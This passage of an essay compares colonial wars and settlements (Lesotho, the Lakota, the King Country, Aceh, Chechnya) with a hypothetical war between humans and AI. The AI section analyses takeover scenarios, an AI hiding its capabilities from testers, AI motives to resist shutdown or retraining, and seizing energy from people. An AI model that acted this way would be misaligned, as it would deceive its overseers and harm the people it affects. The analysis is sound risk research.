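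The Basotho probably escaped what happened to the peoples of the Transkei, whom the Cape defeated in 1880 and 1881. The Transkei stayed under the Cape and entered the Union with it. In 1976 the apartheid government declared the Transkei an independent state, which no other country recognised, and it became part of South Africa again in 1994. If the Cape had won the Gun War, Basutoland would very likely have entered the Union in the same way.

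Bechuanaland stayed out largely through diplomacy rather than fighting, but its rulers were trying to prevent a transfer that had not yet happened. The Basotho were already under Cape rule, and it is hard to see why the Cape would have given them up if governing them had been cheap.

The border protected only the Basotho inside it. According to Kitco's *EXPLAINER-Why Lesotho parliament is debating reclaiming land from South Africa* (2023), about twice as many Basotho live in South Africa as in Lesotho, which has around two million people. Many of those in South Africa live in the Free State, on or near the land the Boers took in the 1860s.

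In March 2023 Tšepo Lipholo, the only member of parliament from his party, proposed a motion to reclaim this land. The idea is much more popular than his party. In a survey by Afrobarometer, an African polling network, 71 per cent of people in Lesotho said their government should do all it could to recover the territory lost to South Africa in colonial times.

The legal case is weak. Lipholo told Newsday, a Lesotho newspaper, that the United Nations had already ordered South Africa to return the land, so there was nothing to negotiate. But the UN General Assembly has no power to transfer territory, and in 1964 African governments agreed to respect the borders they had inherited at independence. Britain had also signed the land away in 1869, in the same settlement that secured the rest of the country. Not all Basotho support the campaign. Moorosi Moshoeshoe, the founder of a heritage group,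 called the campaign's claims misleading, according to the Lesotho Times.

Lipholo himself says the motion failed. Mokhethi (2026) reports in *Lesotho opposition leader faces treason charge* that prosecutors now accuse him of recruiting young men for military training in South Africa to take the territory by force. South African police said they had found no evidence of illegal camps. The memory of lost land has mobilised people, but Lesotho has so far gained no land, and the best-known campaigner for its return faces a possible death sentence.

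### A treaty in court

The Lakota had a document that a court would enforce. In *United States v. Sioux Nation* (1980), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had taken the Black Hills in 1877 without fair payment and owed compensation under the Constitution. The award was the hills' 1877 value of $17.1 million plus simple interest of 5 per cent a year. A century of interest came to about $88 million, bringing the total to roughly $105 million, though some accounts give $102 million.

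The Sioux tribes have never taken the money. They say the land was never for sale and that accepting payment would amount to selling it (PBS, 2011). The law under which they had sued allowed the courts to award money but not land. Ross Swimmer, who oversaw the fund for the government from 2003 to 2009, says in PBS's *Why the Sioux Are Refusing $1.3 Billion* that the government still owns much of the land. It could therefore return a good deal of it without evicting private owners.

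Some tribal members disagree with the refusal. In 2009, nineteen people from eight Sioux tribes sued to have the money distributed. *Lawsuit over Black Hills trust fund dismissed* (Red Lodge, 2011) reports that a victory for them might have forced the tribes to accept the money.

The government has invested the award, and its value probably exceeds $1 billion, or roughly $140 for each acre taken in 1877. The exact balance is secret. When CNN asked for it in 2025, the Oglala Sioux Tribe objected that publishing the figure would lead businesses to bargain harder and create pressure to pay the money out, according to Nauman (2025) in *Black Hills still not for sale, Oglala Sioux Tribe rejects FOIA request*.

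The Lakota have bought back some land. Fortune (2024) reports that a Lakota youth organisation bought 40 acres beside Bear Butte, a sacred mountain near the Black Hills. The Sioux had lost more than 7 million acres in 1877.

It is doubtful that Red Cloud's War won the Lakota the right to compensation. The treaty that ended the war mattered a great deal because it recognised their title to the land, and the Supreme Court held in 1955 that the government need not pay for Native land if Congress had never recognised the owners' title. But the government had planned the Great Sioux Reservation before it negotiated with Red Cloud. The Eastern Shoshone were at peace when they signed a similar treaty in 1868, and they also won compensation in the Supreme Court, in 1938, after the government had settled another people on their reservation. The Lakota award therefore rests mainly on a clause that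 they might have got without fighting.

### The King Country settlement

New Zealand's courts would not directly enforce the Treaty of Waitangi, let alone the promises of the 1880s. Ngāti Maniapoto took their claims to the Waitangi Tribunal, whose recommendations are usually not binding, and then negotiated with the government. In 2019 their representatives told Waatea News that the Tribunal's findings gave them a basis for reviving an agreement the Crown was pretending did not exist.

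The result was the *Maniapoto Claims Settlement Act 2022*. In it, the Crown apologised and accepted that it had broken Te Ōhākī Tapu, the agreements under which the chiefs opened their border. It had promised:

- to give Māori committees a role in the Land Court's work and in local government;
- to take only the land the railway needed;
- not to press owners to sell land they would rather lease;
- to let them sell or lease on an open market.

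The Crown also accepted that the closed border had prevented it from exercising its authority in the district. The Act states that Ngāti Maniapoto sought recognition of their own authority, but does not list that recognition among the broken promises. The Crown had moved only partway from its 2012 position on this point.

Under the settlement, the tribe received 36 sites of cultural importance, three of them shared with another tribe. It gained a role in managing the district's rivers, some commercial properties, and the right to be offered certain other land first if its owners decide to sell. The redress covers only a small part of the lost land. By 1935 Māori owned just 24 per cent of the King Country, having lost about 1.5 million acres. Ngāti Maniapoto had to accept the settlement as final, which ended their right to bring these historical claims before the courts or the Tribunal.

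An earlier settlement had done even less for Ngāti Maniapoto. A commission in the 1920s did not hear their evidence, and the Crown now accepts that the 1946 compensation law that followed did not truly settle their grievances.

Ngāti Maniapoto would probably have got a settlement without the years of closed borders, because New Zealand's settlements compensate for breaches of the Treaty, whichever side a tribe took in the wars. Ngāti Porou, who had mostly fought for the government, settled their claims in 2012. But the closed border gave Ngāti Maniapoto something to exchange in the 1880s, and several of the breaches listed in the Act are of promises the government made to get it opened.

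### Aceh's later wars

In Aceh, the *uleebalang*, the chiefs through whom the Dutch had governed, had got the best terms from the Dutch but were the first to lose them. After Japan surrendered in 1945, the chiefs fought forces led by the *ulama*, the Islamic scholars. The two sides competed for Japanese weapons. The *ulama* also wanted to take over the chiefs' corrupt courts, and many of their followers regarded the chiefs as traitors who would welcome the Dutch back. The chiefs' salaries and secure offices had lost them the popular support that might have protected them. By early 1946 the *ulama* had won, and their forces had killed many of the chiefs and removed the rest from power.

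The Dutch fought until 1949 to recover Indonesia but did not try to retake the Acehnese mainland. The memory of the earlier war was probably one reason, though they were also short of troops and cared more about Java and the plantations farther south. If so, Aceh's reputation helped spare it a second invasion, the kind of benefit Fearon thought a small people might gain from a losing war.

Aceh joined the new republic, but in 1953 Daud Beureueh, a leader of the *ulama*, began a revolt against it, partly because the government had not given Aceh the autonomy its people believed they had been promised. According to *A Short History of Indonesia*, the government concluded by about mid-1956 that it could not win militarily. A patchy ceasefire followed in 1957. Two years later the government recognised Aceh as a special region, with autonomy in religion, education and custom. Beureueh came home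 in 1962 and received a government pension.

The autonomy had little effect in practice. In 1976 Hasan di Tiro founded the Free Aceh Movement. His family had included leaders of the war against the Dutch, and he argued that Aceh had never surrendered, so the Netherlands had no right to pass it to Indonesia. He thus drew both his standing as leader and his legal argument from the memory of colonial resistance. The East-West Center, an American research institute, notes that two peace agreements, in 2000 and 2002, had failed before new talks began in January 2005, weeks after a tsunami devastated the province.

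The *Memorandum of Understanding* the two sides signed in Helsinki that August gave Aceh far more than the Dutch had offered its chiefs. The movement dropped its demand for independence, disbanded its 3,000 fighters and handed over 840 weapons.

| Subject | Short Declaration, from 1898 | Helsinki agreement, 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Each chief to obey the governor-general's orders | Elected Acehnese government, with local political parties |
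| Money | No mention of taxes | 70 per cent of revenue from oil, gas and other natural resources |
| Fighters | No provision | Amnesty within 15 days, and farmland, work or social security |
| Outside enforcement | None | European and Southeast Asian monitors, with binding rulings on disputes |

The monitors partly solved the commitment problem. They supervised the surrender of weapons and the withdrawal of troops in four matching stages, so neither side had to disarm or withdraw completely before the other. But they left at the end of 2006, and by then the government had already weakened one of the main promises. The agreement required the consent of Aceh's legislature for national decisions about the province, but the law implementing it required only consultation.

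A special fund for Aceh runs only from 2008 to 2027, and the government cut about 156.7 billion rupiah from Aceh's allocation in 2025, according to VOI's *Aceh Government Hopes Aceh Special Autonomy Funds Are Not Cut Into Pieces*. Muslim Ayub, an Indonesian member of parliament, warned in May 2026 that the province's government would struggle if the fund ended, according to the House of Representatives' *Muslim Ayub Dana Otsus Aceh Harus Berlanjut Tanpa Batas Waktu*.

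RRI's *The Government Discusses the Progress of the Aceh UUPA Revision* (2026) reports that revising Aceh's governance law has been a legislative priority since September 2025. In May 2026 the House's legislation body adopted the revision as a House bill, which would also strengthen customary law and village government, according to DPR RI's *Baleg Setujui RUU Pemerintahan Aceh Jadi Usul Inisiatif DPR*. In August the law minister said he hoped to finish the revision that year. One option would remove the time limit on Aceh's special autonomy fund, according to *Otsus Aceh Berakhir 2027, Pemerintah Kejar Pembahasan Tahun Ini* (Asmaaysi, 2026).

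It is unclear how much of this Aceh owes to the war against the Dutch. The preamble to the 2006 law, the *Undang Undang Republik Indonesia Nomor 11 Tahun 2006 tentang Pemerintahan Aceh*, links the province's special status to its people's history of struggle and fighting spirit. People in Aceh also still bring up the war. Inside Indonesia describes a student in the provincial capital asking a visiting Dutch writer whether he would apologise for it. But the government made its concessions after Acehnese revolts against Indonesia, and the preamble's wording may be meant to flatter the Acehnese.

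Yogyakarta, on Java, also has special status. Its sultans had kept their throne by working with the Dutch and then backed the republic in the 1940s, so a long colonial war was not necessary for autonomy in Indonesia. In Aceh, the colonial war probably made the later revolts easier to start and sustain. Those revolts won the concessions, but thousands more people died in them.

### When a reputation for resistance brings danger

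The Chechens' history suggests that a reputation for resistance can also harm later generations. In February 1944 the Soviet government deported nearly half a million Chechens and Ingush, a neighbouring people, to Central Asia. It accused them of helping the German invaders, although the German army had barely reached their territory. Probably more than 100,000 died within a few years, and the survivors could not legally go home until 1957.

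Soviet officials regarded the Chechens as unusually rebellious, but they had more recent reasons than Shamil's war. Chechens had revolted repeatedly against Soviet rule, most recently in the early 1940s. The government did not deport the Avars of Dagestan, Shamil's own people, as a nation, but it deported the Volga Germans and the Soviet Koreans, who had never fought a long war against Russia. The nineteenth-century war may have contributed to the Chechens' deportation by shaping their reputation, but such a war was neither necessary nor sufficient for a people to be deported.

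The 1944 deportation became a reason for further resistance. Chechen separatists invoked it, along with Shamil, when they declared independence in 1991. Russia invaded in 1994 and again in 1999. The two wars killed tens of thousands of people, and Chechnya remained part of Russia.

Most Circassians now live outside the Caucasus, above all in Turkey. Circassian campaigners want other countries to recognise the expulsion of the 1860s as genocide, and many also want the right to return. In 2014 they protested against the Winter Olympics at Sochi, where skiers competed near the site of the Russian army's 1864 victory parade.

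Foreign states have recognised the Circassian genocide mainly when they were in conflict with Russia themselves. Georgia's parliament did so in 2011, three years after its war with Russia, and Ukraine's did so in January 2025, while Ukraine was at war with Russia. Russia has not recognised the genocide, and neither vote gave Circassians a right to return.

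## Could humans who were losing to AI bargain for terms?

Colonial conquerors needed food, soldiers and taxes. Several recent writers have applied the same theory of bargaining to artificial intelligence (AI), which might eventually need none of these. In the scenario considered here, AI systems with goals that conflict with human interests are winning a struggle for land, energy and political control, but people can still do them serious damage. The question is whether the AI would have any reason to offer terms, and whether it would keep them.

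Humans and AIs have never fought a war, so the evidence consists of models and arguments. In these, an AI counts as having goals if it reliably acts as though it does, whether or not it feels anything.

### Why might the two sides fail to agree?

The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), uses Fearon's bargaining model to study AI systems that are roughly as powerful as humanity. These systems would not need their own state to fight, because they could pool money, organise strikes and eventually start something like a civil war while living under human governments. The model implies that both sides should prefer some settlement to war, but Goldstein thinks the two sides would be unusually likely to fail to reach it.

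Humans and AI might fail to agree on terms because they disagree about who would win. Suppose that war would destroy a fifth of everything and each side gives itself a 70 per cent chance of victory. Each then expects to get 56 per cent of the original total by fighting, and no division can give both that much. Such disagreements are more likely with AI because test scores are a poor guide to its chances in a war, and its designers cannot fully explain how it reaches its decisions. People may also find it hard to believe that they have to bargain with a machine. In colonial wars the stronger side was usually the one that refused on principle to negotiate, but in a war with AI the losing side might refuse.

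Fighting should correct some of these errors, as it did in colonial wars. But the AI would keep changing, so what people learned about it in the first month might be out of date by the third.

The AI might also have hidden its strength beforehand. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, models people who would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable. If continuing is worth 100 to the AI and testers have a 40 per cent chance of catching it when it pretends to be weak, it will pretend unless the burden of doing so exceeds 60. Even an AI that shares human goals would do this, so people could not infer hostile intentions from the deception. The result holds only if highly capable AIs are not too common.

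Goldstein also expects AI to grow stronger over time, perhaps in sudden jumps, which makes its promises hard to trust. Some of the most important disputes would be about power, such as whether an AI may improve itself or whether people may keep an off switch. A compromise that allows a little self-improvement would also shift power slightly toward the AI. The Finns refused to cede a few islands in 1939 because that, too, would have shifted the balance of power against them.

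Once war began, the two sides might find it hard to limit. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 from a limited war and 0.1 from a total one, but gets nothing if it alone holds back. Human enemies often avoid total war by recognising the same limits, such as a river or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. An AI might have no civilians, and its data centres might stand inside human cities. Surrender also depends on shared conventions. The King Country had the Pūniu River as a ceasefire line, but people fighting an AI might struggle to find an equivalent. Goldstein suggests giving AI systems a territory, perhaps Antarctica, partly to create a border that both sides could respect.

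### How much would the AI lose without people?

Mohseni asks what a peaceful agreement would leave people with, and compares it with their position before AI existed. In the model, people and the AI divide a fixed stock of resources. Four quantities affect the division:

| Quantity | What it measures | If it rises |
|---|---|---|
| AI's independence | The fraction of its output that it could produce without human work, institutions and infrastructure | The AI loses less by ending cooperation |
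| AI's bargaining power | Advantages in the talks themselves, such as patience and speed | The AI gets more of the gains from a deal |
| Cost of conflict for people | The fraction of their pre-AI wellbeing that they lose if talks fail | People will accept less |
| Cost of conflict for the AI | The output it loses if talks fail, as a fraction of its full potential | The AI will concede more |

Suppose new technology makes resources in human hands five times as productive. People then need only 20 per cent of the resources to live as well as they did before AI. An AI that cares nothing for them will leave them that much only if the output it would lose without their help, plus the output it would lose in a conflict with them, is more than 20 per cent of its potential output. If it could produce 90 per cent of that output alone, and would lose another 15 per cent in a conflict, human leverage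 is 25 per cent and such a deal is possible.

If the AI becomes ten times as productive and no longer needs anybody, while the damage people can do stays the same, their leverage falls to 1.5 per cent. This decline is Mohseni's main reason for thinking that exchange cannot protect people indefinitely. The model assumes, but does not prove, that AI will become more independent as it becomes more capable.

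Even when a good deal is possible, people may not get it. Mohseni's second proposition is that an AI with nearly all the bargaining power will give people only enough to keep them doing what it needs, or what they would have if talks failed, whichever is higher. In the example above, if 10 per cent of the resources would keep people working and they could do no better by refusing, they end up with about 62 per cent of their former wellbeing. This holds even if the AI depends on them completely.

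But Mohseni's test, that humans be as well off as they were before AI, is demanding for people who are losing a war. The settlement that rescued the Basotho in 1869 would not have met that standard. An agreement with AI could also fall short of it and still be far better than extinction.

Labour and infrastructure are the strongest things people have to withhold. In late 2026, people still build and staff the chip factories, mine the metals, maintain the power grids and repair the data centres on which AI systems run. Their position is weaker in software, where AI agents already do much of the work. Mohseni identifies two developments, neither of which exists yet, that would end AI's dependence on people: AI that can do all the work people do, and robots that can run the whole supply chain for computing.

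Knowledge is harder to withhold, because people cannot take back what an AI has already learned from their books and code. But a chip factory technician's practical skills may be difficult to copy.

The AI might keep hiring people even after it could do every job better. Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, imagine an AI whose goal is to discover prime numbers. Maintaining its own machines would take computing time away from that goal, so it may prefer to pay people to do the maintenance. That works if the AI is short of chips, because people do not need advanced chips to live. If it is short of energy, people are using energy it needs, and it would do better to take the power stations and "let humans starve in the dark".

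An AI short of chips would need people, much as Britain needed the emirs and their taxpayers in Northern Nigeria. If it were short of energy instead, it would be more like Russia in Circassia, which wanted the land without its people.

People could also make victory harmful to an AI. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI attacked. Colonised peoples who burned their own crops went hungry, but destroying chip factories would hurt the AI much more than it hurt people. To deter an attack, the system would have to survive the AI's first strike, and the AI would have to believe that people would use it.

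### Who would hold the leverage, and who might help?

Some people would have more leverage over AI than others. Mohseni finds that an AI's dependence on human help does not benefit the helpers if the AI can easily replace one group with another. If ten countries can each supply the same chips, they will undercut one another until each accepts no more than it would get if talks failed. Governments in New Zealand and the United States had to ban rival buyers to keep the price of land down, but an AI that was the only buyer would not need such a ban.

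A coalition of suppliers could hold out for better terms, but only if it stayed more united than the Shona chiefs did. AI could also reward the people it most needed and neglect everyone else, much as the Dutch favoured Aceh's chiefs over its villagers. In one of Mohseni's examples, a small group that controls computing stays better off than it was before AI until the AI is almost independent, while the rest of the population needs the AI's goodwill much sooner.

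The Basotho had another power to turn to. People losing to AI would have no human government outside the conflict, but they might find a rival AI. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Henry Thompson (2025) argues that competition between AIs could restrain even one that no government can punish.

In Thompson's model, an AI can take everything people have or only part of it. Suppose that taking everything brings it 100 this year but only 10 a year afterwards, because people move their production to a rival's territory, while taking part brings 40 every year. The AI will settle for part if it values income next year at least two-thirds as much as the same income this year. The same calculation applies to a single dominant AI if plundered people stop producing, so it would do better to tax them, much as a ruler does.

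Thompson also considers an AI that has only one chance to take anything. People could respond by producing just enough for themselves. The AI cannot take goods that people have not produced, so if it wants more, it has to pay in advance. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI does not care about the future.

All of this assumes that people produce something the AI wants and could not get more cheaply by replacing them. If their land or energy is worth more to the AI than their work, even a patient AI has no reason to keep them. Competition between AIs would not help in that case either. Mohseni shows that rival AIs will bid up the price of human help to its full value, but that value is zero once the AIs do not need the help. The rivals might also be copies of one system and act together.

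Competition between AIs might still help people even if the AIs didn't need anything people produced. Britain annexed Basutoland to limit the damage from a Boer victory, not for what the Basotho produced. An AI might likewise protect people to stop a rival from growing stronger. This protection would be less reliable than protection based on trade, since the two AIs could settle their dispute without consulting the people involved.

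Protection might not bring freedom either. Thompson accepts that a dominant AI could behave like a slave-owner who keeps workers healthy enough to be productive.

### Would the AI keep its promises?

Mohseni's fifth proposition is about terms that people accept while the AI is still growing. After a first agreement, people can either halt the AI's development and keep what they have, or let it continue and bargain again with a stronger AI. Suppose halting leaves people with 40 and the AI with 60. Continuing would produce 1,000, but people expect to get only 20 of it. They will halt, although both sides would be better off if development continued and people received 100. If the AI could commit now to giving them 100, they would have no need to halt.

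Ngāti Maniapoto faced a similar choice in the 1880s, when they opened their border in return for assurances. Mohseni advises people to set up ways to bind AI to future terms while they can still stop its development, because a later arrangement will reflect the AI's greater strength. People already losing to AI might have missed the best time to do this.

Giving AIs legal rights is one proposal for making peace last. Salib and Goldstein argue that current law encourages both humans and AIs to strike first. An AI is property, so the company that owns it can shut it down or retrain it if their goals differ, which gives the AI a reason to resist. In their example, each side gets 3,000 if they leave each other alone and 1,000 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing, so each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does.

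A peace treaty between humans and AI would not hold, because after a successful attack there would be no court left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, so that courts could enforce small bargains, such as computing time in exchange for a vaccine. If each trade earned each side 3 units of value, after 1,667 trades each would have gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking.

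This calculation leaves out impatience. If the AI valued each trade 0.1 per cent less than the one before, an endless series of trades would be worth 3,000 to it, and attacking would still be worth more. Salib and Goldstein say that allowing for impatience generally just means more trades are needed, but in this example no number would be enough. However, the payoffs are only illustrative, and real trades could be far more valuable.

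Even where trade is worth more than war, a side that expects an attack may want to strike first. Salib and Goldstein therefore recommend granting the rights early, before AI is dangerous, to show that people intend to cooperate. The offer would be worth much less if people were losing, because their courts might not last long enough to enforce a contract.

Peaceful trade can also transfer most of what the weaker side owns, as land sales did in the King Country. Salib and Goldstein recognise that an AI could use its wealth to become too strong to restrain. They would forbid it from improving its own abilities without human oversight or spending money on weapons or political influence. Those rules would need an enforcer that the AI could not buy or defeat.

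Joe Carlsmith described this difficulty earlier, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Less capable systems have more reason to cooperate with people, and to settle for the power people choose to give them, because taking more would be harder. Carlsmith compares them to a contractor who does the job for his pay and would probably get caught if he stole from the company account. A contractor who was much better at hacking might steal instead. The rewards and penalties would therefore have to keep up with the AI's abilities.

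### Could an AI make better promises than an empire?

An AI might be able to bind itself in ways that no colonial government could. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), Anthony DiGiovanni describes two AIs bargaining over a resource. Each chooses a negotiating procedure and can prove to the other that it will follow that procedure. One AI might demand everything if it can prove that the other would give in, and otherwise accept no less than half. Before choosing a full procedure, an AI can make partial commitments, such as handing negotiations to a successor it designed to bargain in a certain way. The two divide the resource if their final demands are compatible. Otherwise, each does what it committed to do if talks failed, which may mean fighting.

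A promise that people could check by inspecting the AI would be much better for them than one that depended on the goodwill of the next parliament. But DiGiovanni's model is about two AIs, and it assumes that every commitment is fully credible. People would need reliable tools for inspecting an AI that was defeating them, and the AI might understand those tools better than they did.

The ability to make firm commitments could also hurt the weaker side. If an AI irrevocably committed itself to taking 95 per cent, people would have to accept the rest or fight. In DiGiovanni's model, an AI can try to discourage such tactics by refusing to learn what the other side has committed to, so that the threat cannot influence it. If both sides do this, they may end up making incompatible demands. Human governments would find it hard to avoid learning about the other side's commitments or to bind their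 successors, so they might need AI negotiators of their own.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) considers how such negotiators could make threats less harmful. Under its proposal, an AI agent would care about preventing some harmless event as much as it cares about preventing real harm to the people it represents. An opponent could then threaten the harmless event instead, and people would lose little if the opponent carried out the threat. For this to work, the opponent has to believe that the agent cares about both equally.

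Giving up the means of breaking a promise may be more convincing than any statement. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses how the United States could reassure its adversaries if AI gave it an overwhelming advantage. It could send a signal that would put an insincere sender at a disadvantage, or offer a "foreclosure guarantee," which makes a later attack difficult or impossible. Red Cloud got something similar in 1868 by waiting for the soldiers to leave their forts before he signed a treaty. An AI could leave people in control of power stations it needed, but it could reverse such arrangements more easily as it grew stronger.

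The AI that made a promise might also lose influence to others that had not. Suppose some versions of an AI leave people 20 per cent of the resources and others leave them nothing. If versions that keep more also spread faster, Mohseni finds that the generous ones will survive only if penalties take at least 20 per cent of the others' resources on average. If half of the offenders were caught and lost 30 per cent of their resources, the average loss would be only 15 per cent, so the versions that leave people nothing would take over. The miners in the Black Hills undermined the treaty of 1868 in much the same way.

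### Is a far stronger AI more like a natural disaster?

Some people think that negotiating with a vastly superior AI would be pointless. Goldstein partly agrees. He thinks models of bargaining do not apply when conflict does almost no harm to the stronger side, as when people step on ant-hills. Salib and Goldstein likewise set aside the case of an AI that needs nothing from people and faces no risk in attacking them.

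An AI with goals, unlike an earthquake, could still change what it did in response to an offer or a threat. Thompson argues that even an AI with very strange goals would look for the most efficient way to achieve them. That makes bargaining possible, but the AI might have little reason to concede anything. Suppose that everything in dispute is worth 100, and that in a war the AI would have a 99.9 per cent chance of winning it all but would lose 0.1 from the fighting, whether or not it won. In Fearon's model, the most it would concede is 0.2.

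If AI greatly increased the world's wealth, people might be able to live on 0.2 per cent of it. The calculation also suggests that a small chance of defeating the AI could give people more lasting leverage than the ability to do it a fixed amount of harm. If the prize grew from 100 to 100,000, avoiding a one-in-a-thousand risk of losing it would be worth 100 to the AI, as much as the whole original prize, while avoiding damage worth 0.1 would hardly matter. But the AI would have a strong reason to eliminate any chance of its defeat before it offered anything, and people who agreed to disarm would give up that chance themselves.

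The comparison with a disaster therefore describes the extreme case better than the period before it. How long that period would last is uncertain. Goldstein thinks AI would still have to take people seriously across a wide range of AI abilities. If AI passed through that range in a few months, people would have very little time to show they were hard to beat, whereas colonised peoples often had years.

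### Where does the colonial comparison fail?

Several things that improved terms in colonial wars have only a partial equivalent here.

| What helped the defeated | Colonial example | For people losing to AI |
|---|---|---|
| The conqueror needed them | Northern Nigeria's emirs governed and collected taxes | Strong while people run AI's supply chain, and perhaps worthless later |
| War was expensive for those who chose to fight | The Cape Colony in 1880–81 | The AI would bear its own losses, but these might shrink relative to its output |
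| Another power intervened | Britain in Basutoland | Possibly a rival AI |
| The conqueror's public objected | The campaign in Britain over Bechuanaland in 1895 | No clear equivalent |
| The country was hard to conquer | Thaba Bosiu | Little help if the AI did not need to occupy land |

The most important difference may be that an AI might have no constituency that cared what happened to people. Kgama and his fellow rulers could appeal to British voters because those voters shared their religion and some of their moral beliefs. Conquerors also needed the same air, water and climate as the conquered, so they had to keep the country habitable, but an AI might not have to.

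Other differences favour people. Colonised peoples usually faced an enemy whose factories and capital were thousands of miles away. People today own the factories that AI depends on, and they influence what AI systems learn to value. An AI might therefore care somewhat about people even if its goals partly conflicted with theirs. It might also lack the racial contempt that led some colonial officers to reject any treaty.

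An AI's goals might also be easy to reconcile with human survival. Mohseni accepts that an AI that could get everything it wanted without taking what people have might leave them alone. An AI that always had a use for more resources would be much more dangerous. Suppose such an AI no longer needs people, but they still need 20 per cent of the resources to live as well as before. In the model, it must then give human wellbeing at least 24 per cent of the weight in its decisions. If its capability rises a hundredfold, the minimum rises to 97 per cent. These percentages depend on how the model measures each side's gains, but the minimum keeps rising if the AI's use for resources grows without limit and human needs do not shrink to match.

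Colonial rule also ended in most countries that Europeans did not settle in large numbers. Some gains from resistance took a century, and they depended on the conquerors leaving or changing their minds. As Thompson points out, an AI has no natural lifespan. If its goals also stayed the same, people who accepted poor terms in the hope of improving them later might never get better ones.
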